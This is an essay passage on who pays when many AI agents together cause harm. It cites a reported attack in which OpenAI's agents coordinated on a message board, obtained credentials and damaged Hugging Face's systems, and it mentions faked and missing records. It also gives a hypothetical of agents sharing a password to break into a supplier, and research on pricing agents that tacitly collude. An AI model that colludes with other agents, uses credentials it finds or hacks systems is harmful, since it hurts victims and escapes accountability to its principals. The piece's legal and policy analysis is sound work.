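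OpenAI was the developer, deployer and principal of every agent, so Hugging Face has one company to claim from. Suppose instead that 700 plumbers each send an agent to a heating supplier's website to compare prices. The plumbers don't know one another, and they bought their agents from ten software companies. The agents start leaving notes for one another on a trade forum. One agent finds a password, the others use it, and together they do £700,000 of damage to the supplier's systems.

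Every plumber gave reasonable instructions, and every software company tested its agent alone and found nothing wrong. Testing agents alone may miss the danger. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on OpenAI's message board achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. A responsibility gap is more plausible for the plumbers than for OpenAI, because OpenAI's staff had warnings. It becomes less plausible for the software companies as attacks like the one on Hugging Face become well known, because the companies can then be expected to test agents in groups.

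Reid and colleagues provide a framework for deciding who can do something about such risks. It has three tiers, based on the minimum governance that the interacting agents share:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation | That organisation, on its own |
| **Federated governance** | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each over its own agents, and all of them through the rules |
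| **Open environments** | No central authority | Many separate parties, through public infrastructure and collective action |

OpenAI's tests belonged in the top tier, and the plumbers' agents are in the bottom one. The plumbers' agents would move to the middle tier if the supplier admitted only agents whose owners had signed its terms, which could settle in advance who pays for what. The framework helps show a company where its own controls stop working. But a system can change tiers without anyone deciding that it should, as OpenAI's did when its agents reached the internet. Reid and colleagues also leave out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, which is when the other members would most want to know who pays.

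### Harm without a wrongful act

The plumbers' agents broke into a computer system, so the supplier can point to something unlawful. But agents can also cause harm together without any of them breaking a rule. In tacit collusion, for example, competing sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether software would learn to do this. They gave each of two simulated sellers a simple learning program. In every round, the programs set their prices knowing only the prices from the round before, then learned from the profit they made. They couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. The economists measured the outcome like this:

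profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earn as much as a monopoly would. Across a wide range of settings, the programs' average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main version it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, and human cartels deter it in the same way.

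These programs were much simpler than AI agents and took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. Customers lose money but may have nobody to sue, because competition law mainly forbids agreements and the sellers never made one.

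Cascades can also happen without any wrongdoing. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how, using the example of a riot that people join once enough others have. Suppose 700 savers have agents that watch the same bank. One agent withdraws its owner's money for ordinary reasons. A second withdraws once one agent has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for 699. All 700 withdraw, and the bank fails. But if the second agent had waited for two withdrawals instead of one, the cascade would have stopped after the first. The bank's survival depended on that agent's setting, yet waiting for one withdrawal is hardly less reasonable than waiting for two.

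### Four ways to deal with the loss

The heating supplier still has £700,000 of damage. The table compares four remedies by what someone must know to use each one, and by who bears the loss if some of the plumbers can't be found.

| Remedy | What somebody has to know about the actors | Who bears the missing plumbers' part |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint liability** | At least one liable party who can pay | The parties the supplier can find |
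| **Shares by contribution** | Every principal, and what each agent did | The supplier |
| **Duties on the forum** | Which accounts are acting together, but not whose they are | The forum, if it neglected its duty |
| **Collective insurance** | That AI agents caused the damage | Everyone who pays into the fund |

Under joint liability, the supplier could claim the whole £700,000 from any liable plumber, who would then have to recover £1,000 from each of the others. If tracing and suing each one costs £1,500, the plumber won't try. Courts also generally require each defendant to have done something wrong, so a plumber who took reasonable care might owe nothing.

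Britain has tried both joint liability and liability by share for cases where several employers exposed the same worker to asbestos and the worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. In May 2006 the country's highest court held that each employer owed only its own share of the damages. Workers therefore could not recover full compensation when a former employer had gone out of business, and within three months Parliament made each employer liable for the full amount again for that disease.

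Joint liability is easier to justify for the companies that make and sell agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, which would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, but experts doubt that current US law covers rogue agents. Contracts may also shift the cost back to customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider could use such a term to argue that the plumbers should pay.

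Dividing the loss by contribution is difficult, even though it seems fairer, because contributions are hard to measure. If each share depends on whether the attack would have happened without that owner's agent, almost every owner owes nothing, since removing any one typical agent would not have stopped it. The owner of the agent that found the password would owe the entire loss, because there would have been no attack without that agent.

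Game theorists have a less extreme method, called the Shapley value. Imagine the agents join one at a time in a random order, and all the harm is assigned to the agent whose joining makes the attack possible. Each agent's share is the proportion of possible orders in which the harm is assigned to it. If the attack needed the password and only one other agent, the finder's owner owes £699,000 and the other plumbers about £1.43 each. If it needed at least 350 others, the finder's owner owes £350,000 and the rest about £501 each. The bill depends on how many agents the attack needed, and people may never know that number. It also doesn't depend on who had the idea. In the Hugging Face attack, the agent that found the credentials was responding to another agent's request for them.

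Measuring contributions also takes detailed records. Wijk and colleagues had one company's files, help from its staff and about $400,000 of free computing, and still found faked and missing entries. The supplier would need records from ten software companies, and the cost could use up much of what it hoped to recover. The owner of an agent that refused to join in would also need records to prove they owe nothing.

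Courts sometimes accept a rougher estimate of each defendant's share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant, although she couldn't prove who had made the pills. Each maker's liability depended on its share of the market. A court could similarly divide the supplier's loss among the ten software companies by the number of agents each had running. The court would need sales figures instead of transcripts, but a company with careful agents would pay as much per agent as a company with careless ones.

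The forum's operator could act before the damage was done, without identifying any of the plumbers. The law could require it to watch for accounts that act together, suspend them, keep records and warn likely victims. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts in June and early July, but the company resumed the tests anyway, which suggests that the duty would have to include acting on what the operator finds. Agents can also move to other sites. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents shared files through Hugging Face's own site, so a broad duty on platforms could make a victim like Hugging Face partly responsible for the attack on it.

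Platforms may be better placed to deal with tacit collusion, since a marketplace can change its rules without accusing anyone. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest simulated a marketplace that gave sellers that cut their prices more exposure to customers. They found that this could benefit customers, but that the marketplace might have to take each seller's past behaviour into account. It would then need to recognise sellers over time, and a seller could escape its record by returning under a new name.

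Collective insurance requires the least information about who did what. If 70,000 agents cause £700,000 of losses in a year, a fund could charge £10 per agent, and the supplier would only have to prove its loss and that AI agents had caused it. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which each buys its own insurance and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that covers. But the country has fewer than a hundred working reactors, and the regulator knows where they all are, whereas someone who runs an agent at home could easily avoid paying. It would therefore be simpler to charge the companies that develop models.

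A fund with a flat charge gives nobody much reason to be careful. It could charge less for agents from software companies with good records, but it would then have to find out whose agents caused each loss.
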